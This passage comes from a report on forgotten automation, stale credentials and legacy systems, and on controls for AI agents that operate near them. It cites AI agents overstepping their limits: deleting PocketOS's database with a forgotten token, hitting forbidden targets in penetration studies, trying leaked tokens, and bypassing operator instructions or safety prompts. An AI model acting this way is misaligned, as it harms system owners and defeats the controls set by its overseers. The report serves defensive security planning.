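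The choice of models, by contrast, means the study now understates what agents can do. The AI Security Institute reports that the downloadable model GLM-5.2 got as far through a simulated company network as Claude Opus 4.5, which is newer than any model ARTEMIS used. The strongest commercial models have since solved the institute's much harder Zero Energy range. Agents have also become better at using graphical interfaces, so a current agent might well find the TinyPilot weakness.

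Leftover credentials can affect an experiment even when its designers control the whole network. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) accidentally left administrator passwords in the contained test network they used for *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. Their self-spreading AI program spread faster in that run, which they excluded from their main results.

### Comparisons since the university study

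In the closest later comparison, *Beyond Automation* (November 2026), Yu, Zhang and colleagues recruited 40 testers and paired them by experience. One member of each pair could use Claude Code running a DeepSeek model, and the other could not use any language model. Each tester had eight hours on an identical copy of a test network, most of which was not directly reachable from outside. The researchers also ran the same AI set-up without a tester.

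| Result | 20 humans without AI | 20 humans with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Average number of valid findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Found a weakness on an internal machine | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Actions against forbidden targets | 8 in total | 505 in total | 73 |

The AI working alone scored above the average of both groups without getting into the internal network. It found many weaknesses in the outer zone, which suggests that a high score can come from a shallow search. A human working without AI got the highest individual score, 158.

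The numbers of forbidden actions are harder to compare, because four of the testers with AI accounted for 87% of their group's total. But 15 of the 20 testers with AI took at least one forbidden action, compared with two of the 20 without it. No agent did so in the university study, where someone watched and could stop it. In Yu and colleagues' study, the testers were in charge of the AI and often restrained it, but this did not reliably keep it within the permitted targets.

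Such limits are a particular problem for forgotten equipment. If the owner lists permitted targets one by one, a machine that nobody remembers won't be on the list. A careful tester will leave it alone, but an agent that strays off the list may still reach it. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by permitting whole ranges of addresses, which included any forgotten machines within them.

Agents also lead on speed in hacking contests. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a November 2025 contest in which teams using AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams. Among the top 5% of teams, the ratio was only 1.69, and one human team solved all 36 challenges while the best AI team solved 32. The contest is almost as old as the university study, and competitors knew from the challenges where to look.

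Finding leftover automation is more like searching without a target. In *AI Agents vs Humans*, the security company Wiz pointed agents at a whole domain instead of one challenge at a time. The agents no longer solved all nine challenges, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. They jumped between sites and seldom followed a promising lead far, whereas the human tester narrowed the search when something looked interesting. Still, each success cost only $1 to $10, so an attacker could afford a lot of inefficient searching.

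A review of 111 studies found a similar weakness in longer attacks. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) reports that agents handle single stages well but lose track of which credential belongs to which machine between stages. On one benchmark, complete attacks succeeded 31% of the time. Incalmo, which had found nothing on the university network, reached its targets in 37 of 40 laboratory environments. The versions of Incalmo may differ, but the contrast is a reason to be cautious about laboratory results.

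The reviewers also want test systems to restore every file, permission and scheduled task that an agent changes, and to measure how well they do so. Otherwise, a test could add to the leftovers it was meant to find, as OpenAI's agents did when they left behind a copy of a signing key.

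## How organisations list the automation they have forgotten

Penetration testers report a forgotten machine only when they find a weakness in it. The organisation needs a fuller list that also includes, for example, an overnight script that works perfectly but that no current employee could repair.

### How much there is

Nobody has counted forgotten automation directly. The closest figures cover leaked credentials, credentials that organisations rarely replace, and old government computer systems.

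GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that developers added 28.65 million new passwords, keys and other secrets to public code on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Some of these may not have worked. About 45% were general kinds, such as ordinary passwords, that GitGuardian can't test automatically.

The company's yearly retest is better evidence of neglect. Of the credentials it confirmed as working in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and just over 64% in January 2026, so about one in twelve of those still working stopped during that year. At that rate, half of the remaining credentials would still work about eight years later. Some probably belong to services in active use, so they would be exposed but not stale.

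The SANS Institute's *2026 SANS State of Identity Threats & Defenses Survey Insights Event* (2026) reports that only 8% of organisations replaced more than three-quarters of their software's credentials every 90 days. The institute surveyed over 500 security professionals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs*, and 85% of them were in the United States.

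SANS also says that 92% fail to rotate "the majority", but its own figures don't support this. *SANS 2026 ITDR Report* (Greene, 2026) reports that 59% rotate fewer than half each quarter, and ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates* reports that 15% don't know their rate. If those groups don't overlap, about 18% rotate between half and three-quarters, which is a majority. It is safer to say that at least 59% rotate fewer than half.

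Some of these figures come from organisations with something to sell. GitGuardian sells software for finding and managing leaked credentials, so alarming numbers help its business. The retest is fairly safe from that bias, because a key either works or doesn't. SANS sells security training, and sponsors paid for its survey, although Greene says they had no part in designing or analysing it.

GitGuardian and SANS both attribute the neglect to staff's fear of breaking something. A single key may sit in a build system, several code repositories and another team's settings. Without records of what depends on the key, a team can't replace it safely, so the key stays in place and goes stale.

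### Why governments don't have a total

*Information Technology* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, states that the extent of old technology in the federal government is unknown. GAO asked 24 agencies to name the three systems most in need of replacement and got a list of 69. The 11 that scored worst were between 23 and 60 years old. Eight of those used outdated programming languages, and seven had known security weaknesses.

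Listing forgotten systems is difficult partly because agencies define "legacy" differently. The Department of Defense applies the word to systems due for retirement within three years, which, taken literally, excludes an old system that nobody plans to retire. NASA considers obsolescence, cost, security and importance to its mission, and some agencies have no standard definition. The Commerce Department couldn't tell GAO whether all the hardware running one 30-year-old system still had support, because the information for the Census Bureau was missing.

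GAO first recommended nearly a decade ago that the White House budget office tell agencies to identify legacy systems, and the office had not done so by July 2025. A House bill introduced in April 2026 would require an inventory of every legacy system, according to CGI's *Modernizing federal enterprise*. CGI, a consultancy, would benefit from the resulting work.

The British government tried to count its legacy systems but has since stopped. The National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025) reports that departments had at least 228 in March 2024. Horton (2025), in *Government defences outpaced by hostile states and criminals*, reports 319 across government by January 2025, about a quarter of them rated red for risk. The increase probably reflects fuller reporting, since ten months is a short time for 91 systems to become obsolete. Civil Service World's *Departments have underestimated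 threat posed by cyberattacks, MPs warn* reports that 15% of the public bodies asked did not know the state of their legacy technology.

A minister said in a written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), that the technology department suspended this reporting in 2025 because it burdened other departments. As a result, the government has no comprehensive account of which systems departments have since fixed or switched off. The department's top official said in a May 2026 letter, summarised in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026), that the 2024 data left out the health service, the police and local councils, and that nobody had updated it. The Government Digital Service's *Understanding our digital systems* shows that a new approach to collecting the data was delayed from June to autumn 2026 because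 the team responsible was not fully in place.

The government that gave up counting faced a real burden. One official told MPs that extending the list was "not a resource-free exercise", Computer Weekly reports. Even a finished count would reveal little about small leftovers. These exercises cover named systems, many of which have staff and budgets, so none would include the wholesaler's payment script. They also measure age more than neglect.

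### Where to look, and what each source misses

An organisation that wants to include its small leftovers has to piece the list together from several imperfect sources.

| Source | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Account directory | Logins that the organisation manages centrally | Logins that an outside service manages, such as a bank's |
| Scheduler entries | Jobs that start at set times | Dormant code, and jobs that another program starts |
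| Code search | Keys and passwords in program files | Keys in chats, tickets and shared folders |
| Network traffic | Which machines communicate | Anything that stays silent during the recording |
| Last-use records | Accounts and keys that seem idle | Whether an idle one has a yearly job to do |
| Invoices | Services and support that the organisation still pays for | Free tools and scripts that staff wrote themselves |
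| Interviews | Why something exists and what depends on it | Whatever only departed staff knew |

Suppose the wholesaler looks for its payment script after somebody has switched off the nightly schedule. The scheduler no longer lists the script, and the script produces no network traffic. A search of the firm's code repositories won't find it because it sits in a shared folder. The directory may list the service account but not the login at the bank. The accountant who could explain the setup left six years ago. The bank's monthly invoice is probably the best place to start, because it would show that the firm still pays for automated payments. The bank may also be able to supply the date of the last login.

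Code searches are popular because software can do them quickly. In GitGuardian's data on organisations' internal leaks, 68% of incidents appeared only in code and 28% only in other places, such as the chat service Slack and the ticketing tool Jira. The other 4% appeared in both, so searching one finds few of the leaks in the other. Staff often paste credentials into chats while fixing something urgent, which may be why GitGuardian rated more of those leaks as critical.

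After a code search, people can also fix the wrong things first. Many organisations test whether a found key works and ignore those they can't test. GitGuardian estimates that this misses the 46% of critical secrets that have no automatic test. GitGuardian sells a way to rank these secrets, so the exact share deserves some caution, but the reasoning is sound, because a scanner that can't reach the wholesaler's bank could not confirm that the password works.

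*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) examines how to find AI agents that staff have installed without approval. Network records show an encrypted connection but not which program opened it, and they miss an agent whose model runs on the same laptop. Lists of installed software miss a home-made script of a few dozen lines because it has no installer.

Detecting agents by their behaviour also fails, because many ordinary tools hold a connection to a remote service and run commands, just as agents do. Canale and Soulis built harmless programs that acted like agents while talking to a non-AI service, and two simple behavioural rules flagged every one. Their own detector also checks which service a program is talking to. It flagged none of the harmless programs and found every agent in most runs, but it caught an agent that worked intermittently in only about one scan in three. They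 tested it on one computer with 12 artificial agents, so the results are better evidence of where each method fails than of how often.

The date an account was last used doesn't reliably show whether its owner still needs it. An account that has been idle for eleven months may be used to calculate the annual tax return. Recent logins may also come from an intruder. After the break-in at Colonial Pipeline, the most recent logins to the old VPN profile were presumably the attackers'.

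Using invoices to list forgotten automation works best in a small firm. *Rewiring the state* (2026), by the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, quotes Joe Hill of the think-tank Re:State, who said that public spending on digital technology "is not particularly comprehensively mapped". Hill said officials had tried to map it but found the exercise too slow to repeat every year.

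Comparing the sources is more useful than perfecting any one of them. An account with no matching employee may be orphaned. A scheduled job whose program appears in no code repository is probably undocumented. A supplier that the finance team pays every month but no manager recognises is worth contacting.

### Listening instead of scanning in old plants

In an office, staff can fill some of these gaps with an active scan, which sends messages to every network address and records which devices reply. In an industrial plant, this can do damage because old controllers have little processing power and may freeze or restart when they receive an unexpected message.

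In 2005, Sandia National Laboratories, a US research centre, described two accidents caused by network scans. A simple scan of a live control network made a nine-foot robotic arm swing half a turn, although its controller had been on standby. Another scan halted a control system in a chip factory and ruined $50,000 worth of silicon wafers.

Plant engineers therefore prefer passive listening. The switch that connects the machines sends a copy of their messages to a recording computer, which never transmits anything. After a few weeks, the recording might show that one address requests the level in a tank from another every second, and that a third machine connects to the manufacturer each Sunday, which could be a maintenance connection everybody had forgotten.

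The recording will miss the controller of a standby pump that runs only in floods, as well as devices that connect by a separate cable and never use the switch. Someone still has to walk around the plant, open the cabinets and compare the equipment with the drawings. If engineers need an active scan, they can try it on a spare controller first or wait for a planned shutdown.

### What a useful record contains

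Finding a leftover helps only if somebody records enough for others to act on. Six fields cover most of what the next person will need to know. The entries below describe the Railway token that an agent used to delete PocketOS's database.

| Field | Entry for the PocketOS token | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | PocketOS. Neither public account of the incident names a person in charge of the token | Ask who would replace it tomorrow |
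| Purpose | Adding and removing custom web domains | Find the program that uses it |
| What it opens | Everything its owner had on Railway, including the live database | Ask Railway what this type of token allows |
| Last use | 24 April 2026, by the agent. The date of the last change to a domain is not public | Look in the logs for use that fits the purpose |
| Expiry | Not public | If it has none, set a date to review it |
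| What breaks if it stops | Changes to domains. Existing domains would probably keep working | Replace it at a quiet time and watch for errors |

If PocketOS had filled in this record from memory before the incident, it would have entered "custom domains" as what the token opens. That entry describes the token's purpose rather than its scope, so the most important field would have been wrong even though the record was complete. Records therefore need separate fields for purpose and scope, and only the issuer or a careful test can establish the scope.

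The record should also list where copies of the credential are stored. In late 2025, attackers used malicious code packages to search 6,943 computers for secrets. GitGuardian later analysed what they took and found that each credential that still worked appeared, on average, in about eight places on the same machine, so deleting one copy would have made little difference.

The last field is the hardest to fill in and probably the most valuable, because people don't replace old credentials for fear of breaking something. It's also much easier to fill in on the day somebody creates the credential than six years later. A firm could refuse to issue a new key until its record has an owner and a review date. That wouldn't uncover credentials that have already been forgotten, but it would stop the backlog from growing while staff work through it.

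### What rules and guidance require

Financial firms in the EU have the strictest general duty to keep such lists. Article 8 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires them to document which business functions depend on computer systems, what equipment, software and data support those functions, and how they all connect. Firms must update their inventories periodically and after every major change. All but the smallest must also assess the risks of their legacy systems at least once a year, and before and after connecting systems to each other.

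The Act's definition of a legacy system covers technology that has reached the end of its life but "is still in use" and supports the firm's work. This fits a forty-year-old payments mainframe, but not Power Peg, which Knight Capital had not used for nine years, or a forgotten key to a modern service. The general inventory might include both, but only if the firm lists things as small as a code function or a key. More detailed rules under the Act require firms to record certain details of each asset, including its owner, the business function it supports, its exposure to outside networks and the date when support ends. They don't require the date it was last used, which is often the best clue that it has been forgotten.

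The main documents for industrial plants are advisory. In August 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies published guidance on listing operational technology. They advise owners to combine physical inspection with a network survey and to sort equipment by function and importance. The priority details include each device's maker, model, location, network address and user accounts. An inspector recording the user accounts can also check for default passwords like those attackers used at the Polish wind and solar farms.

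Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its partners followed in September 2025 with guidance on keeping a "definitive record" of a plant's systems. The guidance puts more weight on connections, including those that outside suppliers use, and tells owners to protect the record, since a list of every device and every way in would save an intruder weeks of work. An AI agent with access to the company's shared files could read it in seconds. That is a good reason to restrict access to the record, but owners still need one because their staff use it and intruders can make their own map.

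CISA's directive of February 2026 is narrower and sets deadlines. It requires US federal civilian agencies to find and remove network-edge devices, such as routers and firewalls, that no longer get security updates from their makers. Agencies had three months to inventory devices on a list CISA supplied and have a year to remove them. They have 18 months to remove other unsupported edge devices they identify, and two years to set up an ongoing process for finding such devices.

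The directive avoids the definition problem that GAO had, because manufacturers announce when support ends. An agency can also start from CISA's list instead of its staff's memories. Scripts written by employees have no end-of-support date, so this method won't work for most of the leftovers in the public cases. It also wouldn't find an old profile like Colonial's on a gateway that is still supported.

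### Forty years of pension rules

Organisations list some systems in their inventories without fully knowing what those systems do. Services Australia calculates age pensions on a mainframe system about 40 years old. The agency told auditors in 2024 that no available document lists the rules the system applies, according to iTnews' *Services Australia to document 40 years of business rules in core ISIS system*.

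An update in June 2010 introduced an error into the calculations that remained unresolved for a decade and led to overpayments of A$19.8 million. Tests after the update missed it. Staff were unlikely to notice it, because the agency trained them to trust the system's figures and gave them little practice in working out a pension by hand. The agency also had no process for calculating payments independently. It has now agreed to write the rules down.

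Reading a program to recover its rules shows only what it does, so someone who had faithfully documented this system in 2015 would have recorded the error as a rule. To find the error, they would have had to compare the program with pension law, or calculate some payments independently from the law and compare the results. Where the law and the program disagree, experienced staff can help determine whether an odd-looking step is a mistake or a deliberate response to a court ruling.

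AI could do much of the reading. The technology department's letter says that a pilot at Britain's environment department used AI tools on old code and completed nine months of work in four weeks. That result doesn't measure accuracy. *Leveraging LLMs for Legacy Code Modernization* (2024), by Diggs, Doyle and colleagues, examined the accuracy of comments that language models wrote on old code, some of it from a health records system and some in mainframe assembly language. Human raters found the comments generally complete and free of invented content, though assembly language caused more trouble. No automatic measure reliably predicted which comments were good. Models have improved greatly since 2024, but there is still no published error rate for a live system like the Australian one.

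Even a low error rate would matter. If an AI tool describes 1,000 pension rules and gets 99% right, ten are wrong and nobody knows which. One possible check is to calculate the payments for several thousand past cases from the tool's description alone and compare them with what the system paid. A mismatch means the description is wrong or incomplete. A match would show that the description is faithful to the system, but whether the payment was correct would still depend on the law.

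### AI agents as the next leftovers

Organisations are now creating automation faster than before, including AI agents. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a 12-week study by Arrakis Security of thousands of its customers' agents. About 76% of the agents that were switched on had not run in 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180. These idle agents kept their credentials and connections. When an agent falls out of use, "in most companies nobody owns it," according to Tal Baron, the firm's chief executive.

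Arrakis sells security for agents, and its customers may not be typical. The 60-day figure also includes agents that run once a quarter. The 180-day figure is more convincing, because only an agent that runs once or twice a year would have a good reason to be idle that long. Even if half of the agents idle for 180 days had such a reason, more than a fifth of all the agents would be leftovers, even though few companies had used the technology for more than two years.

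About a quarter of the dormant agents could be started from outside the organisation through an unsigned webhook, a web address that starts the agent without checking who sent the message. In some cases, knowing the address was enough. Unlike a script, an agent started this way might also take on a new task from the message. It would then be a confused deputy, using its own permissions on a stranger's behalf with nobody monitoring it.

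Agents' credentials often end up in files that other programs can read. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files in public code in 2025, of which 2,117 were confirmed to work. Popular setup guides had told users to put secrets in these files. An analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, the programs that offer these tools, found that 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on fixed keys or tokens (cited in Ganesan, 2026, *Agent Authenticator*).

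Coding agents may also leave credentials in the code they help write. Across 2025, 3.2% of public code changes made with Claude Code contained a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public changes. The gap had nearly closed by December, after Anthropic released a newer model, so GitGuardian's headline that changes made with Claude Code leak secrets twice as often is out of date.

Listing the agents is only part of the job. Canale and Soulis point out that agents also write scripts, schedule jobs and install packages with the rights of whoever runs the agents, and that no inventory includes what they create. Some of those creations are agents themselves. Suppose the wholesaler's agents have left behind 100 small tools, and each month these tools add 10% to their number while staff retire 5%. The firm would have about 180 after a year. If staff retired 10% a month, the number would stay at 100.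 Canale and Soulis stress that their own version of this model is not a measurement, and nobody has published the real rates. The wholesaler could work out its own rates by recording who asked for each tool and when somebody last needed it.

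## How old automation, and agents near it, are constrained

After listing forgotten automation, the owner still has to secure it by removing each item, restricting what it can do, or isolating it. Removal is the most thorough option, but it is risky when nobody knows what the item is for.

### Retiring a leftover in stages

Suppose the wholesaler has found its old payment script and believes that nobody needs it. Deleting it immediately would be a gamble, so the firm retires it in four stages:

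1. It disables the script by asking the bank to suspend the login, without deleting anything.
2. It waits long enough to cover the job's longest likely cycle, including the end of the financial year.
3. During the wait, it watches the bank's records for failed logins and listens for complaints from suppliers.
4. It deletes the script, the login and every copy of the password, and updates its records.

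Suspending the login removes most of the danger on the first day, and the bank can restore it quickly if someone needs it. Waiting costs little money, but someone has to remember the script a year later. Knight Capital stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but neither disabled nor deleted it.

Watching doesn't catch every mistake. If the script also checked invoices for duplicates, its absence would cause an occasional double payment but no error message. An AI agent might also undo the first stage by restoring the suspended login when a manager asks why it fails. The firm should therefore not give agents permission to restore retired accounts.

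Removing a process can make sense even if it is still in use. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance advises organisations to consider reducing or eliminating low-value processes, which may be less risky than handing them to an agent.

### Rotation and the four credentials Cloudflare missed

Rotation suits a credential that a program still needs. It locks out anyone who holds an old copy, but the owner must find and update every program that uses the credential. It fails when the owner overlooks a credential, as the internet company Cloudflare did in 2023.

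*Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, is Cloudflare's own account of the incident. In October 2023 attackers broke into Okta, which manages logins for other companies, and thousands of Cloudflare's credentials leaked. Cloudflare meant to replace them all but missed one access token and three service accounts, because staff mistakenly believed they were unused.

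Cloudflare's belief that the credentials were unused was a poor reason not to replace them. Cancelling an unused credential breaks nothing, and if the credential turns out to be in use, something stops working and the owner learns what it was for. If the "thousands" of leaked credentials numbered at least 2,000, Cloudflare replaced at least 99.8% of them, but the ones it missed were enough for the attackers to get in.

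On 15 November the attackers used the token and one service account to get into Cloudflare's internal wiki and bug tracker. The service account had administrator rights over the bug tracker, and the next day they used it to create what looked like an ordinary employee's account, so that they could keep their access if Cloudflare removed the service account. Replacing the stolen credentials would then no longer have been enough, because that doesn't remove what an intruder has already created.

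The attackers read 202 wiki pages and 36 bug-tracker tickets, including tickets about replacing secrets and about Cloudflare's response to the Okta theft. They also gathered 76 source code repositories, which Cloudflare treated as stolen. On 23 November they added the service account to an administrators' group, which triggered an automatic alert within two minutes. Staff disabled the account 35 minutes after the alert.

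Cloudflare then replaced every production credential, more than 5,000 in all, in a separate effort from the incomplete replacement after the Okta theft. Much of its technical staff worked on the wider clean-up until 5 January. They also searched tickets and code for forgotten secrets and reinstalled the software on every machine in the company's global network. Few organisations have the resources to do this.

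### Narrower scopes, and a gateway for systems that cannot change

Narrower permissions would have limited the damage from one of the credentials Cloudflare missed. The credential was for a service account used by Smartsheet, an outside planning application, and the account's administrator rights let the attackers install remote-control software on the server. With fewer rights, they might have read tickets but would have found it harder to keep their access.

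To narrow a program's permissions, its owner has to work out which ones it uses. One way is to record the program's requests for several weeks and then withdraw the permissions it didn't use, although this may remove one that it needs only once a year. Some services don't offer narrow enough permissions, as seems to have been the case with Railway's tokens.

Access to some old systems can't be restricted within the systems themselves. An industrial controller that carries out any correctly formed command has no permissions to withdraw, and staff may be afraid to alter a forty-year-old payments program. The owner can instead put a modern gateway in front of the system. This program receives every request first, checks who sent it, passes on only approved kinds of request and keeps a log. It also holds the old system's password, so users don't need it. At a waterworks, a gateway could let office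 staff read the level in a tank but block any attempt to change it.

Somebody has to build and maintain the gateway, and if it breaks, the old system becomes unreachable. The gateway protects the system only if there is no other way in. Railway's newer connection for AI tools had this weakness, because an agent could still use the older connection. A carelessly built gateway can also become a confused deputy, passing on requests it should have refused. The old system can't catch these requests, because every request appears to come from the gateway.

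### Separate networks and one-way links

Separating networks limits where an intruder can go with a working credential. One of the accounts that Cloudflare missed gave access to a cloud environment with no route to the company's global network or customer data. The attackers also tried to access a server in a Brazilian data centre that had not yet opened, and failed even though an access rule that should have blocked them was not in force.

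Prince and colleagues compare this separation to a ship's bulkheads. Cloudflare sells products for separating networks, so it has an interest in crediting them. However, the security firm CrowdStrike also investigated and found no activity that Cloudflare had missed.

Separation is inconvenient because legitimate work also has to cross the boundary. Staff add exceptions for it, and some stay in place after they are no longer needed. At Hugging Face, one stored VPN key was enough to cross the boundary.

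In an industrial plant, engineers can make the boundary physical with a one-way link, or data diode, which has only a transmitter on the plant's side and only a receiver on the office's side. Readings can leave the plant, but no command can come back over the link, even if the sender has a valid password. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which eight other agencies co-wrote, recommends one-way transfer for plant data that has to reach business networks. It also recommends having the plant push data out rather than giving an AI system lasting access to the plant's network.

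Nobody can repair a controller over a one-way link, which is a problem for a small utility that depends on a distant contractor. The receiver also can't send a request for lost data. The link doesn't protect the plant if somebody has left a contractor's modem connected elsewhere, or if an engineer brings in an infected laptop.

### Backups and decoy credentials

A backup is useful only if whatever destroys the original can't also destroy the copy. The backups that PocketOS could see did not meet this condition. It is safer to keep a copy with another provider, under a credential that neither the live system nor any agent holds, and to block its deletion for a fixed period.

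Keeping backups takes storage, and staff need to practise restoring the data. Backups don't protect against theft. They may also fail if an error corrupts the data slowly, because the good copies can expire before anyone notices. The error in Australia's pension calculations, for example, lasted a decade.

A decoy credential is a key or password that opens nothing. The owner leaves it where an intruder might look, and any attempt to use it raises an alarm. No program needs the decoy, so there is no legitimate traffic to hide the attempt.

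Decoys should work well against agents that try whatever they find. At Hugging Face, an agent tested all 14 leaked tokens it discovered. The company couldn't tell from the alarm whether the agent was an attacker's or its own, but it would want to be alerted in either case.

Decoys take little effort to set up, but they only give a warning. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so an alarm could have helped only if it cut off the agent automatically. An alarm that relies on a person also fails if nobody acts on it, as happened with Knight's warning emails. An agent may also find a real key before it finds the decoy.

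### Why an instruction does not enforce a limit

An owner can also tell an agent in its prompt to leave old systems alone. This makes unwanted access less likely but can't rule it out. A language model receives the instruction as text, along with its task, the files it has read and any error messages, and chooses its next action based on all of them. It may decide that the rule doesn't apply, or give more weight to finishing the task. A permission check runs in a separate program and depends only on the requester's identity and the requested action, so the model's reasoning doesn't affect the result.

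The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance warns that agents pursuing an objective may bypass even the system-level instructions their operators set. It also describes a hypothetical agent that installs security updates and can write to files across the company's devices. A malicious insider who isn't on the IT team asks it to install an update and tidy up the firewall's logs, and the agent deletes the logs. Removing the agent's access to the logs would have prevented this, whereas an instruction to obey only the IT team would have left the agent to decide whether to comply.

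Safety software that runs inside the agent has a similar weakness. Ganesan cites coding agents whose safety prompts could be bypassed by settings files in the code they were working on.

Instructions are still worth writing because they can cover situations nobody considered when setting the permissions. The owner can test whether the permissions are adequate by assuming that the agent ignores every instruction and asking what it could then reach.

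### What an agent should be given

An agent should have its own identity rather than borrow a person's or a script's. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance recommends that each agent have its own cryptographic keys, and that organisations keep a register of approved agents and refuse access to all others. This avoids the problems of a shared credential like OpenAI's. Separate identities leave organisations with more identities to retire eventually, so the guidance also recommends regularly comparing the register with the agents that are running.

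A separate program can issue a credential for a single task when the task begins. The credential covers only the systems involved and expires soon after the task should end, so finished tasks do not leave stale credentials behind. This gives little protection against an agent that misuses its access immediately. The issuing program also needs lasting authority of its own, which makes it an attractive target.

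The agent should also start without the machine's stored settings and with only the files its task requires. Goel used a version of this remedy in the scenario where all ten unprotected runs had been unsafe, removing secrets from the agent's environment. But a secret can still reach the agent indirectly, for example if the agent starts a job that fails and prints a key in its error log.

A list of permitted actions narrows the agent's choices further. The Australian guidance advises checking permission each time the agent acts, because a decision made at start-up can become outdated. But a permitted action can start automation that the list does not restrict. Goel describes a confined agent that can start automated software jobs, which run elsewhere with much broader access. The wholesaler might let an agent edit the invoice folder and start the payment script. Each permission looks modest,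 but together they let the agent pay anyone. The owner therefore has to know what each permitted action can set off, which is difficult if the script is undocumented.

A person should have to confirm any action that can't be undone. Goel rates human approval as the most secure option for sensitive operations, but also the one that most reduces the agent's autonomy. People who receive too many requests may start approving them without reading them. Each request also has to include the consequences of the action, which a bare request to delete PocketOS's volume would have left out. Making more actions reversible, as Railway did with its 48-hour delay, leaves people with fewer requests to consider.

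The Australian guidance suggests that several agents could approve moderate-risk actions, and that people could join them in approving the most serious ones. Approval by agents takes less human time but is probably a weaker safeguard. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent that had hesitated went ahead after another told it to.

### The Agent Authenticator

Ganesan's November 2026 paper combines many of these controls in a design called the Agent Authenticator. The design borrows from passkeys, which let people log in with a key that stays in secure hardware and works on only one website. An agent can't use ordinary passkeys by itself because a person has to approve each login.

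In Ganesan's design, a program separate from the agent holds a different key for each service and signs the agent's requests. Before the agent can use a key, a person signs a mandate that lists the permitted services and actions and sets an expiry date. The person must also approve each risky action individually, for example on a phone. The software that runs the agent, rather than the model, identifies each connected service, so a hostile web page can't trick the model into logging in to the wrong one.

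Ganesan identifies four classes of failure in five incidents from 2025 and 2026. The design addresses each of them, but old systems leave gaps:

| Class of failure | Remedy in the design | Gap with old systems |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets that the agent and nearby programs can read, and that work from anywhere | Keys stay in secure hardware | Old tokens left in files still work |
| Safeguards that run inside the agent | A separate program enforces the limits | They don't apply to requests that bypass that program |
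| Access that is too broad and lasts too long | A signed mandate limits actions and time | An old service can't check the mandate |
| No way to tell the agent's actions from a person's | A signed record links each action to a named person | An old service may see only a shared token |

For services that don't support newer login methods, Ganesan proposes that the authenticator obtain an old-style token through an intermediary and never show it to the model. The design then records the action at no higher than the second-lowest of its four assurance levels. This would help the wholesaler, whose agent could request a payment without seeing the bank password.

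Ganesan's design might not have protected PocketOS. The agent would have had its own key, and its mandate could have ruled out deleting storage. But the forgotten Railway token would still have been in its file, and Railway would have accepted it from anyone. The design assumes that every request needing a credential goes through the authenticator, and an agent that finds a working token can bypass it. PocketOS would also have had to cancel the token or block requests that bypassed the authenticator.

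Ganesan judges that the design would have blocked three of the five incidents and contained the other two. The three include the Nx attack, because Ganesan expects that the malware would have found no credentials on the machines. This holds only if developers had also moved their own keys into secure hardware, since the malware took people's credentials as well as agents'. The judgement is more convincing for Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading program that stole publishing tokens and used them to add itself to the victims' software packages, because the design would require a person to approve each release. Ganesan has not yet built a full version, so these are informed predictions rather than test results.

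### Official and professional guidance

OWASP, a nonprofit foundation known for its lists of software risks, published two relevant lists in 2025, the first of which, in January, covers non-human identities. Identra's *What is the OWASP Non-Human Identity Top 10?* reports that this list ranks risks by how easy they are to exploit, how common and detectable they are, and how much harm they do. Improper offboarding, the failure to remove an identity that nobody needs any more, ranks first.

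*OWASP Non-Human Identities Top 10 ja*, an unofficial Japanese translation, lists the other nine risks, which include leaked secrets, excessive privileges, long-lived secrets, poor separation of environments and reuse of one identity for several purposes. Several of the public cases fit risks on the list, including Microsoft's old test application (improper offboarding) and OpenAI's shared package credential (reuse). According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, OWASP made the list partly because of the attack on Microsoft and the Okta theft that exposed Cloudflare's credentials.

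*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, December 2025) links most of the ten AI agent risks it lists to real incidents. The risk closest to the PocketOS case is identity and privilege abuse, which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises as agents unintentionally reusing, escalating or leaking credentials or access they have inherited.

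Another entry covers confident, polished explanations that persuade people to approve harmful actions. This risk is a further reason not to rely on human confirmation alone, particularly if the agent writes the request. The list also introduces "least agency", which the security company Aikido explains as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. Least agency extends least privilege, which limits what an agent can reach, by also limiting what it may decide by itself.

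For industrial plants, CISA and its partners state that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They advise owners to test AI away from the live plant first, to limit its active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to keep a way to fall back on conventional automation or manual operation if the AI fails. Somebody must therefore still understand the old automation, but the agencies warn that relying on AI can erode manual skills, which were already dwindling at Colonial Pipeline.

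The agencies also warn that some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection. They advise buyers to require details of these features in the contract and to keep the ability to switch them off. Otherwise, replacing an old controller could introduce new automation that the plant's staff don't understand.

The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Letting a coding agent reach a company's live database would be hard to reconcile with that advice.

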